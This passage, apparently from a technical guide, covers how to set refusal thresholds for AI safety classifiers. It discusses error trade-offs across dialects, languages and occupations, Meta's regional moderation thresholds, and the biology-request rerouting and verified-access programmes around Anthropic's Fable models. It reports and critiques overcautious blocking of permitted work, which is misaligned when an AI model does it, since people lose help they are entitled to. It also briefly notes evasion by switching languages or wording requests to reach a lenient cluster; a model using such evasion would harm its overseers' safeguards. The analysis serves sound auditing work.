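Meta has made a choice of this kind for its social networks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It decided to focus its proactive enforcement on illegal content and severe violations, and to rely more on users' reports for other violations. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to efforts to reduce mistakes. A chatbot's operator can rely much less on users' reports, because often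 only the person who asked for an answer sees it.

Users can treat categories differently only if the classifier allows it. Wang and Li, who developed a competing product, object that Qwen3Guard has only a strict and a loose mode, neither of which can be adjusted for a single category.

### A decision procedure

1. For each category of harm, write down who suffers from a miss and who suffers from a false refusal, and roughly how many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent one miss.
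2. Use that ratio to choose a provisional threshold. Check what share of the requests near it are really harmful in each group, using a realistic mix of traffic.
3. Set a maximum false refusal rate and a maximum miss rate that apply to every group. Make the limit on misses strictest where outsiders could be badly hurt, and the limit on false refusals strictest where a miss does little damage.
4. Among the settings that meet both limits, choose the one with the lowest total cost. If large differences between groups would still be unacceptable, add a limit on the difference, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) suggests for miss rates.
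5. If no setting meets both limits for some group, record that the classifier is not good enough for that group. Do not make another group's results worse just to close the gap.
6. Publish the limits, and say who may change them and on what evidence, so that complaints about lost detections can't quietly undo them, as happened with the British police's threshold.

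## Choosing between one threshold, several thresholds and retraining

When a classifier's error rates for some group exceed the operator's limits, the easiest remedy is to move the shared threshold. The operator can also give groups separate thresholds, adjust the scores, translate requests before scoring them, retrain the classifier, or send doubtful cases to a reviewer.

### One threshold, set for the worst-served group

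In the invented example, a threshold of 2.41 gave a false refusal rate of 0.8% for group A and 2.8% for group B. The operator has to raise the threshold to 2.83 to bring group B's rate down to 1%.

| Threshold | False refusal rate, A | False refusal rate, B | Miss rate, A | Miss rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| 2.83 | 0.24% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| 1.91 | 2.8% | 7.9% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

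The classifier now blocks about 310 of every 100,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000. But it misses more than twice as many harmful requests in each group, and the ratio between the groups' false refusal rates rises from 3.5 to 4.2. The remedy therefore suits an operator who wants to cap every group's false refusal rate rather than equalize the rates.

An operator who worries more about misses would consider A the worse-served group. Lowering the threshold to 1.91 reduces A's miss rate to 1.8%, but the classifier then blocks 7.9% of B's harmless requests.

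All this assumes B's scores are only shifted. If the classifier is also worse at separating B's harmful and harmless requests, as in the second version of the example, raising the threshold to 2.83 increases B's miss rate from 13.8% to 25%.

With a shared threshold, nobody has to guess a user's dialect, and users can't get a more lenient threshold by switching languages. But its failures are hard to notice because people rarely complain about harmful requests that got through.

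### A threshold for each group

If B's scores differ from A's only by a shift, a separate threshold of 2.91 for B gives it the same error rates as A without changing A's. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition*, tried separate thresholds on Balanced Faces in the Wild, a dataset they built with 20,000 photographs of 800 people, 100 from each of eight subgroups (Asian, Black, Indian and white women and men). With one threshold, false match rates differed between subgroups by up to a factor of two. Using a separate threshold for each subgroup brought all the rates close to the intended one.

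Robinson and colleagues also report a small gain in accuracy. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the system accepted 47.9% of same-person pairs on average, up from 47.4%, and the rate rose in every subgroup. A rise in every subgroup is hard to explain, because a subgroup with too many false matches needs a stricter threshold, which can only reject more same-person pairs. The rate should therefore have fallen in some subgroups. This makes the reported gain in accuracy less credible than the more equal false match rates.

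A later paper on the same dataset, *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021), calls separate thresholds impractical for most uses because the operator needs labelled test data for every subgroup and has to know which subgroup each new face belongs to. In the paper's example of a single threshold, a vendor's promised average false match rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 7,500 if all the users are Asian women.

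Separate thresholds can also make a network look fairer in tests than it would be with a single threshold. Linghu and colleagues call such fairness results "overly optimistic". In their tests, when each group had its best threshold, accuracy varied less between groups for a larger network than for a smaller one (a standard deviation of 0.67 points, compared with 0.93). With one threshold for everyone, the larger network's false matches were more unequal than the smaller network's on all three test sets. A buyer who relied on the first result and then used a single threshold would have chosen the less fair network.

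### Separate thresholds for 51 languages

The most detailed evidence for text is *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), which tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice-assistant commands in each of 51 languages. The models chose among 59 possible meanings for each command. The system acted on the top choice if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the command to a person.

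OpenAI's model got "hey siri what's the time" right in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its probabilities were 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the system would have acted only on the English version. When a model got a command right in both English and another language, the system acted on the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The rate was higher for English in all 150 combinations of model and language.

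Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. They set the thresholds on half of the commands and tested them on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits. English still had higher coverage, the share of requests that the system decides automatically. For Microsoft's model, coverage was 81.1% in English and averaged 63.1% in the other languages. Across the three models, English led by 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points.

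These leads do not prove that separate thresholds made matters worse, because the first measure counts only commands that the model got right in both languages, while coverage counts all commands. Averaged over the languages, separate thresholds held the error rate near 5%, as intended. But as in Du and colleagues' study, they could not make the models equally useful in every language. Individual thresholds were also unreliable, because about half produced error rates above 5% on the commands held back for testing.

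Like Du and colleagues' study, this one doesn't show whether a safety classifier would block too much or too little in another language, because low confidence could lead to either error. A strict classifier will block a harmless request if it has low confidence that the request is safe, and a lenient one will let a harmful request through if it has low confidence that the request is harmful.

### Meta's regional thresholds in October 2023

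Meta has used separate thresholds for whole regions. It normally hid a comment as hateful only if its system estimated at least an 80% chance that the comment broke the rules. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, it moderated comments from part of the Middle East more strictly by lowering this threshold to 40%, and later lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone.

The exact percentages come from one newspaper article, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, by Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague (Wall Street Journal, 2023). A letter to Meta from Senator Warren's office and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* repeat them, but both rely on that article. The change to tougher moderation is well established, because BBC reporters later saw leaked documents about it (*How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*)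 and Meta confirmed it, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook 'Restricted' Palestinian News Content*.

If the scores were calibrated probabilities, we could work out from the thresholds how Meta weighed the two errors. By the earlier formula, f / (f + m), a threshold of 80% would mean that Meta considered a missed comment a quarter as bad as a wrongly hidden one. At 40%, a miss would be 1.5 times as bad, and at 25%, three times as bad.

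A Meta spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules and that the company had to lower the threshold to match the results in other regions. This argument works only if the scores did not already reflect the difference. A classifier calibrated for the territories would already give more of their comments high scores, so lowering the threshold as well would count the difference twice. If the scores were instead calibrated for the wider region, a score of 25% could mean a true probability of 40% in the Palestinian territories, but only if the ratio of rule-breaking to harmless comments was twice as high there.

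Either calculation needs reliable scores, and Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools performed poorly on the Palestinian Arabic dialect. The Intercept (2023), citing the Journal, noted that Meta wasn't using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Speakers of the two languages were therefore under different systems, not just different thresholds.

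Meta also lowered the thresholds for automatically removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, found that this made Meta less likely to miss posts that broke its rules but more likely to remove posts by mistake. In one case, Meta's system removed a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal. It based both decisions on a classifier score, without human review.

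The frequency of such mistakes is unknown. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship but says they are not necessarily representative. An error rate also cannot be calculated from a collection of cases.

An engineer at Meta had warned that the change to comments could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta called its measures temporary, but the thresholds for removing posts were still below their old levels on 11 December 2023, according to a copy of the Board's decision held by CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law. Meta later said it had reversed the temporary changes but did not say when. An operator that sets a regional threshold in an emergency should give it an end date and immediately start measuring both kinds of error.

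### Whether the law allows group-specific cut-offs

*FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) points out that rules on discrimination or privacy may prevent a system from using people's demographic groups. These rules differ between countries, and it is unsettled how they apply to refusal thresholds.

The clearest ban on using different thresholds for different groups is in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot's refusals, but it could apply to a company that used a classifier to score job applicants' test answers. Government bodies also face strict constitutional limits on treating people differently by race. Federal civil rights statutes do not generally list language or dialect as protected traits,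 though courts have sometimes treated language as a stand-in for national origin. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which applies to businesses, does list primary language.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, but not language. Setting a threshold according to a user's race could be direct discrimination, which a service provider generally cannot justify. A single threshold that disadvantages speakers of a dialect could be indirect discrimination if those speakers mostly belong to one ethnic group, unless the provider shows that the threshold is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by not doing enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race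 or sex.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. The Race Equality Directive applies to private services and covers racial or ethnic origin, but does not list language. Data protection law also restricts processing data that reveal ethnic origin. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but a chatbot's safety classifier may not count as high-risk.

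A threshold based on the language of a request is usually easier to defend than one based on the user's ethnicity. A threshold based on dialect falls between the two, because detecting African American English is close to guessing the user's race. An operator should take legal advice before basing a threshold on language or dialect.

### Adjusting scores without group labels

FairCal avoids the need to know anyone's group. Salvador and colleagues designed it for checking whether two photographs show the same person, and it leaves the existing face-recognition network unchanged:

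1. Take a set of photograph pairs with known answers, and run every photograph through the network, which turns it into a list of numbers.
2. Sort these lists into 100 clusters with K-means, a standard method for putting similar lists together. Nobody labels the clusters by ethnicity or sex.
3. For each cluster, take all the pairs with at least one photograph in it. Fit a curve that converts a similarity score into the probability that the pair shows the same person.
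4. For a new pair, calculate the similarity score as usual and find the cluster of each photograph. If both are in the same cluster, use that cluster's curve.
5. If they are in different clusters, use both curves and average the results, giving more weight to the cluster with more pairs.
6. Compare the resulting probability with one threshold for everyone.

In step 5, if the clusters contain n₁ and n₂ pairs and their curves give probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

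probability = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

If one cluster has 3,000 pairs and a probability of 0.70, and the other has 1,000 pairs and a probability of 0.40, the weighted average is 0.625. This method gives a high score less weight in a cluster where pairs of different people often score high.

In one test, with the threshold set for an overall false match rate of 5%, Black people had false matches 15 times as often as white people. FairCal reduced that ratio to 1.2. It also made one of the weaker networks more accurate, raising the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% from 11.2% to 20.6%. Accuracy rose because FairCal uses each photograph's cluster, which adds information that the similarity score lacks.

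The adjustment helped much less at strict thresholds and with the strongest network. With one of the weaker networks, it cut the average deviation in the groups' false match rates from 0.68 to 0.28 percentage points at an overall rate of 1%, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 points at 0.1%. With the strongest network, the deviation fell from 0.72 to 0.63 points at 1% and from 0.12 to 0.11 points at 0.1%. Since refusal thresholds are often strict, an operator should not expect the fifteenfold difference to shrink as much in a safety classifier.

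The same steps could work on requests, but text would probably cluster by topic as well as by dialect. The operator would need labelled harmful and harmless examples in every cluster, and an attacker who found a lenient cluster could word requests to fall into it. FairCal also keeps the order of the scores within each cluster, so it can correct a shift in the scores but can't make them better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Salvador and colleagues warn that a substantially different dataset would most likely require new calibration. An operator can check whether recalibration is needed by comparing the adjusted probabilities with the true share of harmful requests.

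### Translating requests first

If a classifier works best in English, the operator can translate every request into English before scoring it. Yao and colleagues did this for the 50,000 non-English commands in their study, using GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows how far English leads the average of the other languages, in percentage points.

| Decision model | Acted on at 0.9, original | Acted on at 0.9, translated | Coverage at 5% errors, original | Coverage at 5% errors, translated |
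|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2 | 0.8 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Microsoft | 11.7 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Perplexity | 8.6 | 1.4 | 18.9 | 10.8 |

(The two columns for 0.9 count only commands that the model got right in both languages.)

Translation nearly removed the gap at the 0.9 threshold. With OpenAI's model, the share of Swahili commands that the system acted on rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English. But the error rate among accepted Swahili answers also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%, so English kept a larger lead than at 0.9 when every language had to meet the same error target. With OpenAI's model, the other languages' coverage at that target improved too little to distinguish from chance.

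The commands were originally in English, so translating them back could recover the originals and make translation look more effective than it is. About 18% of the translations matched the English exactly, apart from details such as punctuation, but the gap still shrank when Yao and colleagues left these out. They also tested 640 requests written by native speakers in each of five African languages. For Microsoft's model, translation raised coverage from 43% to 81% and accuracy from 70% to 92%.

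Translation causes problems for safety classifiers that it doesn't cause for voice commands. A translator may refuse to translate a harmful request, which is one reason *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate instead of a language model to prepare safety data. It may also soften a threat or add harmful content that wasn't in the original. In October 2023, Instagram's automatic translation turned profiles containing the word "Palestinian", an emoji and a harmless Arabic phrase into "Palestinian terrorists". A classifier that saw only the translation could have flagged these profiles even if it worked well on English text.

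Translation also adds a delay and exposes the user's words to another system. The operator can check the translations by having native speakers compare a sample of them with the originals, especially where translation changed the classifier's decision.

### Retraining on balanced data

Retraining is slower and more expensive, but it can improve separation. In face recognition, balancing the training data alone gives mixed results. Linghu and colleagues trained the same network twice, once on a dataset with four equally represented ethnic groups and once on a larger, unbalanced dataset. On one test set, the Gini coefficient for false matches was 0.64 after either training. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, it was 0.44 after balanced training and 0.82 after unbalanced training.

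Their own method concentrates on the pairs most likely to cause false matches. For each photograph in a batch of training data, it finds the ten most similar photographs of other people from the same demographic group, and trains the network to distinguish them from it. The method needs group labels during training but not when the network is in use. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.34 for the larger network, but only from 0.44 to 0.42 for the smaller one. Accuracy rose slightly for both networks.

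On the first test set, the coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for the smaller network, but this is very weak evidence of improvement. The coefficients reported for that test set are all close to multiples of 1/33, as they would be if the four groups had only about 11 false matches in total. If so, moving one false match from one group to another could change the coefficient by 0.06, as much as the entire drop.

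For text, Kim and colleagues nearly removed the dialect gap in an easy test by putting 1% of the training prompts in dialect. Joshi and colleagues at Nvidia retrained a safety classifier on a much larger scale. They started from an English safety dataset, had a language model adapt culturally specific examples to other cultures, and translated the results into eight languages. They then translated each example back into English and kept it only if a safety model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. The final dataset had 386,661 examples in nine languages.

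The retrained classifier averaged an F1 score of 84.2 out of 100 across eight tests, compared with 64.2 for an English-only classifier built on the same base model. Plain translation accounted for most of the gain, since a version without the cultural adaptation scored 81.7. On one test of prompts in 17 languages, training on four languages worked nearly as well as training on twelve, with scores of 84.3 and 85.3, while training on two scored 79.1.

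These scores don't show whether false refusals became more or less common. F1 combines both kinds of error, and at least one of the eight tests seems to contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on it. An operator should therefore compare both error rates in every language before and after retraining.

Equal treatment after retraining can also come with more errors. Yao and colleagues tested an older classifier that its developer had trained on all 51 languages. At a threshold of 0.9, English led by only 1.8 points, but up to 13.9% of the accepted answers in a language were wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the three newer models.

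Retraining usually changes the scores, so the operator has to choose the threshold again.

### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer or a second model

With two thresholds, the classifier can allow low-scoring requests, block high-scoring ones and send those in between for another check. Suppose the thresholds in the invented example are 2 and 3, and the second check is always right. Compared with a single threshold of 2.41, the false refusal rate falls to 0.135% for group A and 0.62% for group B, and the miss rate falls to 2.3% for group A and 0.6% for group B.

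The reviewers would check about 2,500 of every 100,000 harmless requests. This would include 2.1% of A's harmless requests and 6.1% of B's, so B's users would wait for an answer almost three times as often. Reviewers who don't know B's dialect would also make more mistakes. If they wrongly refused 10% of the harmless requests from B that they checked, B's false refusal rate would double to 1.2%.

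Delays can be unequal even when the model is right. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the share of requests that the model got right but passed to a person anyway is

accuracy − coverage × (1 − error rate among accepted answers)

For OpenAI's model in English, this is 78% − 59% × 94.9%, or 22%. In Swahili it was 32%.

A second model is faster and cheaper than a person. It helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first model, and language models often get the same items wrong. Before relying on a second model for Swahili, an operator should test it on Swahili requests that the first model misjudged.

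### From diagnosis to remedy

| Diagnosis | First remedy to try | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals too high in every group, and misses do little harm | Raise the shared threshold | More misses in every group | Misses rise above the agreed limit |
| Score shift, and the system identifies the group reliably | A separate threshold | Legal risk, and labelled data for each group | More misses as people switch to the lenient language |
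| Score shift, but the group is unknown | Adjust scores by cluster, or retrain with harmless examples of the words that cause the shift | Labelled data for many clusters, or a new model | Adjusted scores no longer match the share of harmful requests |
| Weaker separation in one language | Translate first, then retrain | Delay and mistranslation, then the cost of training | Native speakers find verdicts that the translation changed |
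| Many errors close to the threshold | Send those cases to a reviewer or a second model | Staff, delay and less privacy | One group waits longer or loses more often at review |
| Disputed or biased labels | Have people who know the dialect label the items again | Annotators' time | The gap remains in clear cases |
| Refusals by the main model, without a score | Change its instructions or retrain it | Slow, and may affect other behaviour | The gap remains on matched requests |

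Some remedies work well together. An operator could translate requests while it retrains the classifier, or use reviewers until it has enough labelled data for a separate threshold. It should introduce remedies one at a time where it can, so that it knows which one helped.

### What to monitor after release

Yao and colleagues recommend reporting, for each language, coverage (the share of requests decided automatically at the threshold in use) and the gap on matched requests. The usual measure of calibration error isn't enough. For OpenAI's model, it detected no difference between English and any other language, although coverage differed by up to 32 points. Coverage isn't enough by itself either. Laya, the small open model that Brom also tested, decided 71–83% of the items in every language of another test, but up to 34% of its accepted answers in a language were wrong.

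For a refusal threshold, the operator should track the following for each language or other group it can identify:

- The share of requests that the classifier blocks, reroutes or sends for review.
- The share of blocked requests that reviewers judge harmless, and how often appeals succeed.
- The miss rate on harmful test requests, including requests from testers who switch languages to get past the classifier.
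- The difference in verdicts on a fixed set of matched requests, which the operator sends again after every change to the model, translator or threshold.

The operator should also repeat the last test on a regular schedule, because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Yao and colleagues, for instance, tested an OpenAI model whose name did not identify a fixed version. The operator should log every change to a threshold, with the reason, the person responsible and, for an emergency measure, its end date.

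## Separate safeguards for verified professionals

A refusal threshold can affect occupations unequally, as it can dialects and languages. Some jobs involve far more of the requests that a classifier is built to catch. For example, a classifier that blocks too much biology inconveniences nurses far more often than accountants.

### The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries. These queries went to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch (HLTH, 2026) and Opus 5 by August. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task, and The Next Web's *‘Access versus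 catastrophe’* calls the over-blocking a running joke.

Anthropic had expected many false refusals and accepted them because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone. People who asked about biology therefore received most of the false refusals so that everyone else could use the model sooner.

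In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to block, and spelled out harmless uses in detail. It asked experts for comments, wrote new training data based on the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, and health professionals with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

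An invented example shows how unevenly such a change can work. Suppose the first classifier reroutes every biology request, and the new one reroutes 15% of everyday biology requests and all research requests. Each person sends 1,000 harmless requests:

| | Everyday biology requests | Research biology requests | Rerouted at launch | Rerouted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
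| Nurse | 300 | 0 | 300 | 45 |
| Vaccine researcher | 100 | 400 | 500 | 415 |

The change reduces the number of rerouted requests for everyone, but by 85% for the nurse and only 17% for the researcher. The researcher was rerouted 50 times as often as the accountant at launch and about 280 times as often after the change.

Most of the researcher's rerouted requests would not count as errors under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic calls it a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside the restricted topics, and virology is a restricted topic. A classifier that followed the rules perfectly would have no false positives by this definition, but it would still send a virologist's harmless requests to the weaker model. An audit by occupation should therefore count requests that the classifier rerouted against its own rules separately from harmless requests that the rules required it to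 reroute.

### What the 85% leaves out

Anthropic's August post doesn't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better separation and how much from a more lenient threshold. Anthropic does report, reassuringly, that the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) and still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research.

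The post also doesn't break the results down by language or occupation. The improvement could be much smaller than the 85% average for people who ask about their symptoms in Swahili.

Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it said the figure was the fall in all biology-related rerouting across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August description is right, the new classifier reroutes about 150 requests for every 1,000 that the first one rerouted. Even if all 150 concerned restricted research, the other 850 were requests that the new rules allow or that the new classifier misses. The September description does not include the change in total rerouting.

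### Later versions of Fable

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards did not allow. Anthropic doesn't say how much came from the new policy and how much from a more accurate classifier. Requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), test a system by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to an Opus model.

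Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives no new figure for false refusals, but it compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, the version with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. This small difference is a poor guide to how often the safeguards affect scientists, because the test may contain little restricted biology, and a weaker model may still complete a rerouted task correctly, in which case the intervention would not lower the score.

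### How verified access works

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax some safeguards for people or organisations they have checked. In effect, the safeguards vary by group, with occupation as the group.

The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Applicants for the lowest, Defense Access, must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access, which covers offensive work, must also show that it does such work. A testing firm can show this with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier, Specialized Access, together with the US government.

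Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, also developed with the US government, does the same for biology. It had enrolled its first participants by late August, when Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that other biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to Opus models for the time being. Life science researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI accepts only organisations as applicants. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a research purpose that fits its institution's mission, someone responsible for monitoring insider misuse, and a way for staff to report misconduct. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

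| Programme | Who can qualify | What it allows | What remains off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cyber, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent |
| Anthropic cyber, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | The same |
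| Anthropic cyber, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same |
| Anthropic life sciences | Vetted life science professionals | Professional biology research and development | Whatever the safeguards in other fields block |
| OpenAI trusted access for biology | Vetted organisations | Biomedical, clinical and public health work, and supervised teaching | Uses outside the approved application |
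| OpenAI special access | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | Help with weapons and other acute risks |

Relaxing one safeguard leaves the others in place. A security tester in the highest cyber tier still faces the ordinary biology classifier. Anthropic also warns approved users that the classifiers may block some work their tier allows.

### Why this differs from a threshold by race or dialect

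Verification relies on documents the applicant chooses to submit, whereas a system usually has to guess a user's dialect. Nobody gets more lenient treatment by changing how they write, though an attacker could steal a member's account. Anthropic addresses that risk by requiring secure logins and frequent replacement of access keys.

Occupation, unlike dialect, is also evidence about why someone is asking. A separate threshold for a dialect can at best correct a fault in the scores. Suppose a million people send the same virology question, and 1,000 of them mean harm. If 90% of the harmless senders pass verification but only 5% of the harmful ones do, the verified group has 899,100 harmless members and 50 harmful ones. About 1 in 18,000 verified senders means harm, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all senders, which can justify answering a question that the operator would block from an unverified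 sender.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) goes further and proposes moving from inspecting content to verifying and monitoring users, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. In the first of its three tiers, research institutions would vouch for their own scientists. The paper argues that content screening suits biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. This argument is strongest for specialised protein-design tools. It is weaker for chatbots, because a classifier can often recognise a dangerous request from its wording, and both companies still block some content for verified users.

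They have good reason to, because a scientist can also mean harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The Yeshiva World's *AI BIOWEAPON ALARM* reports that one case involved work intended for a military research institute, and that Anthropic could not determine whether some of the research was legitimate. Verification confirms who someone is and where they work, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend.

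Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. Members of Anthropic's cyber programme must normally let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A threshold based on race or native language gives an operator no comparable way to respond to abuse, because the operator can't withdraw either one. But the company's discretion also leaves honest members dependent on its judgement.

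### Who gets left out

The invented calculation also has a worse side. The people without verification now consist of 99,900 harmless senders and 950 harmful ones, so about 1 in 106 means harm, more than nine times the original share. An operator that followed the numbers would treat these people more strictly than it did before the programme existed. They would include every harmless person who could not qualify. (The effect is small while a programme has few members.)

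Students are one such group. OpenAI's approved uses include scientific education under an institution's supervision, but this doesn't help students whose college hasn't applied or people who are teaching themselves.

Independent workers do better in cybersecurity than in biology, because individuals can get Defense Access and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But they can't get Red Team Access, even if they have the same skills and certificates as a tester at a large company. A small firm without a recognised accreditation, membership or vulnerability credit needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, so a one-person firm doesn't qualify by that route. All tiers also require a paid account.

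A professional's country can matter as much as their occupation. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations could use it, and the company said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. Export controls had earlier made Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations only after the government approved. A company may therefore be unable to admit a qualified foreign laboratory that it wants to admit. The official rules of a separate Anthropic programme, which gives scientists free credits, bar residents of China, Iran, Russia, Sudan and several other countries. Those rules don't govern the verification programmes, but they show that country of residence can decide a scientist's eligibility before anyone looks at the research.

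Verification does not make a classifier better at Tamil or romanised Hindi. A researcher who writes in a language the classifier handles poorly may find it harder to qualify and, once approved, may still get more false refusals than an English-speaking colleague. If the most influential professionals get separate access, the operator may also feel less pressure to fix the classifier that everyone else uses.

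Some of these exclusions are arguably acceptable. People who don't qualify can still use the public models, and a rerouted request usually gets an answer from another capable model. Admitting everyone who claims to be a student would also defeat the purpose of checking. The exclusions are easiest to defend for the most dangerous requests and hardest to defend for textbook biology, because no one should need a credential to ask about it.

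### Data that would reveal the inequality

Approval rates alone would be misleading, because people who know they are ineligible don't apply. A programme could approve 95% of applicants in every country and still serve almost nobody in some countries. The operator also needs to estimate, perhaps from surveys or professional registers, how many people in each group do the relevant work and what share of them have access.

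With that share, it can calculate the false refusal rate for the whole group:

group's rate = v × (rate with access) + (1 − v) × (rate without access)

where v is the share of the group's harmless requests that come from verified users. Suppose the classifier blocks 5% of harmless research requests from verified users and 80% from everyone else, in every country. If verified users send 60% of the requests in one country and 5% in another, the overall rates are 35% and about 76%. The classifier treats the two countries identically at each level of access, so an audit of the classifier alone would find nothing wrong.

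An operator could publish these figures by country, language, type of institution and career stage, combining groups too small to report without identifying people:

- The number of applications, the share approved, the reasons for rejection and the time each decision took.
- The false refusal rate with and without access, measured on the same harmless requests in each language.
- The miss rate with and without access, and how often the operator withdrew access for misuse.

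The false refusal rates should count requests that the rules deliberately restrict as well as those the classifier flags by mistake. Otherwise the figures would leave out a vaccine researcher whom the system reroutes hundreds of times.
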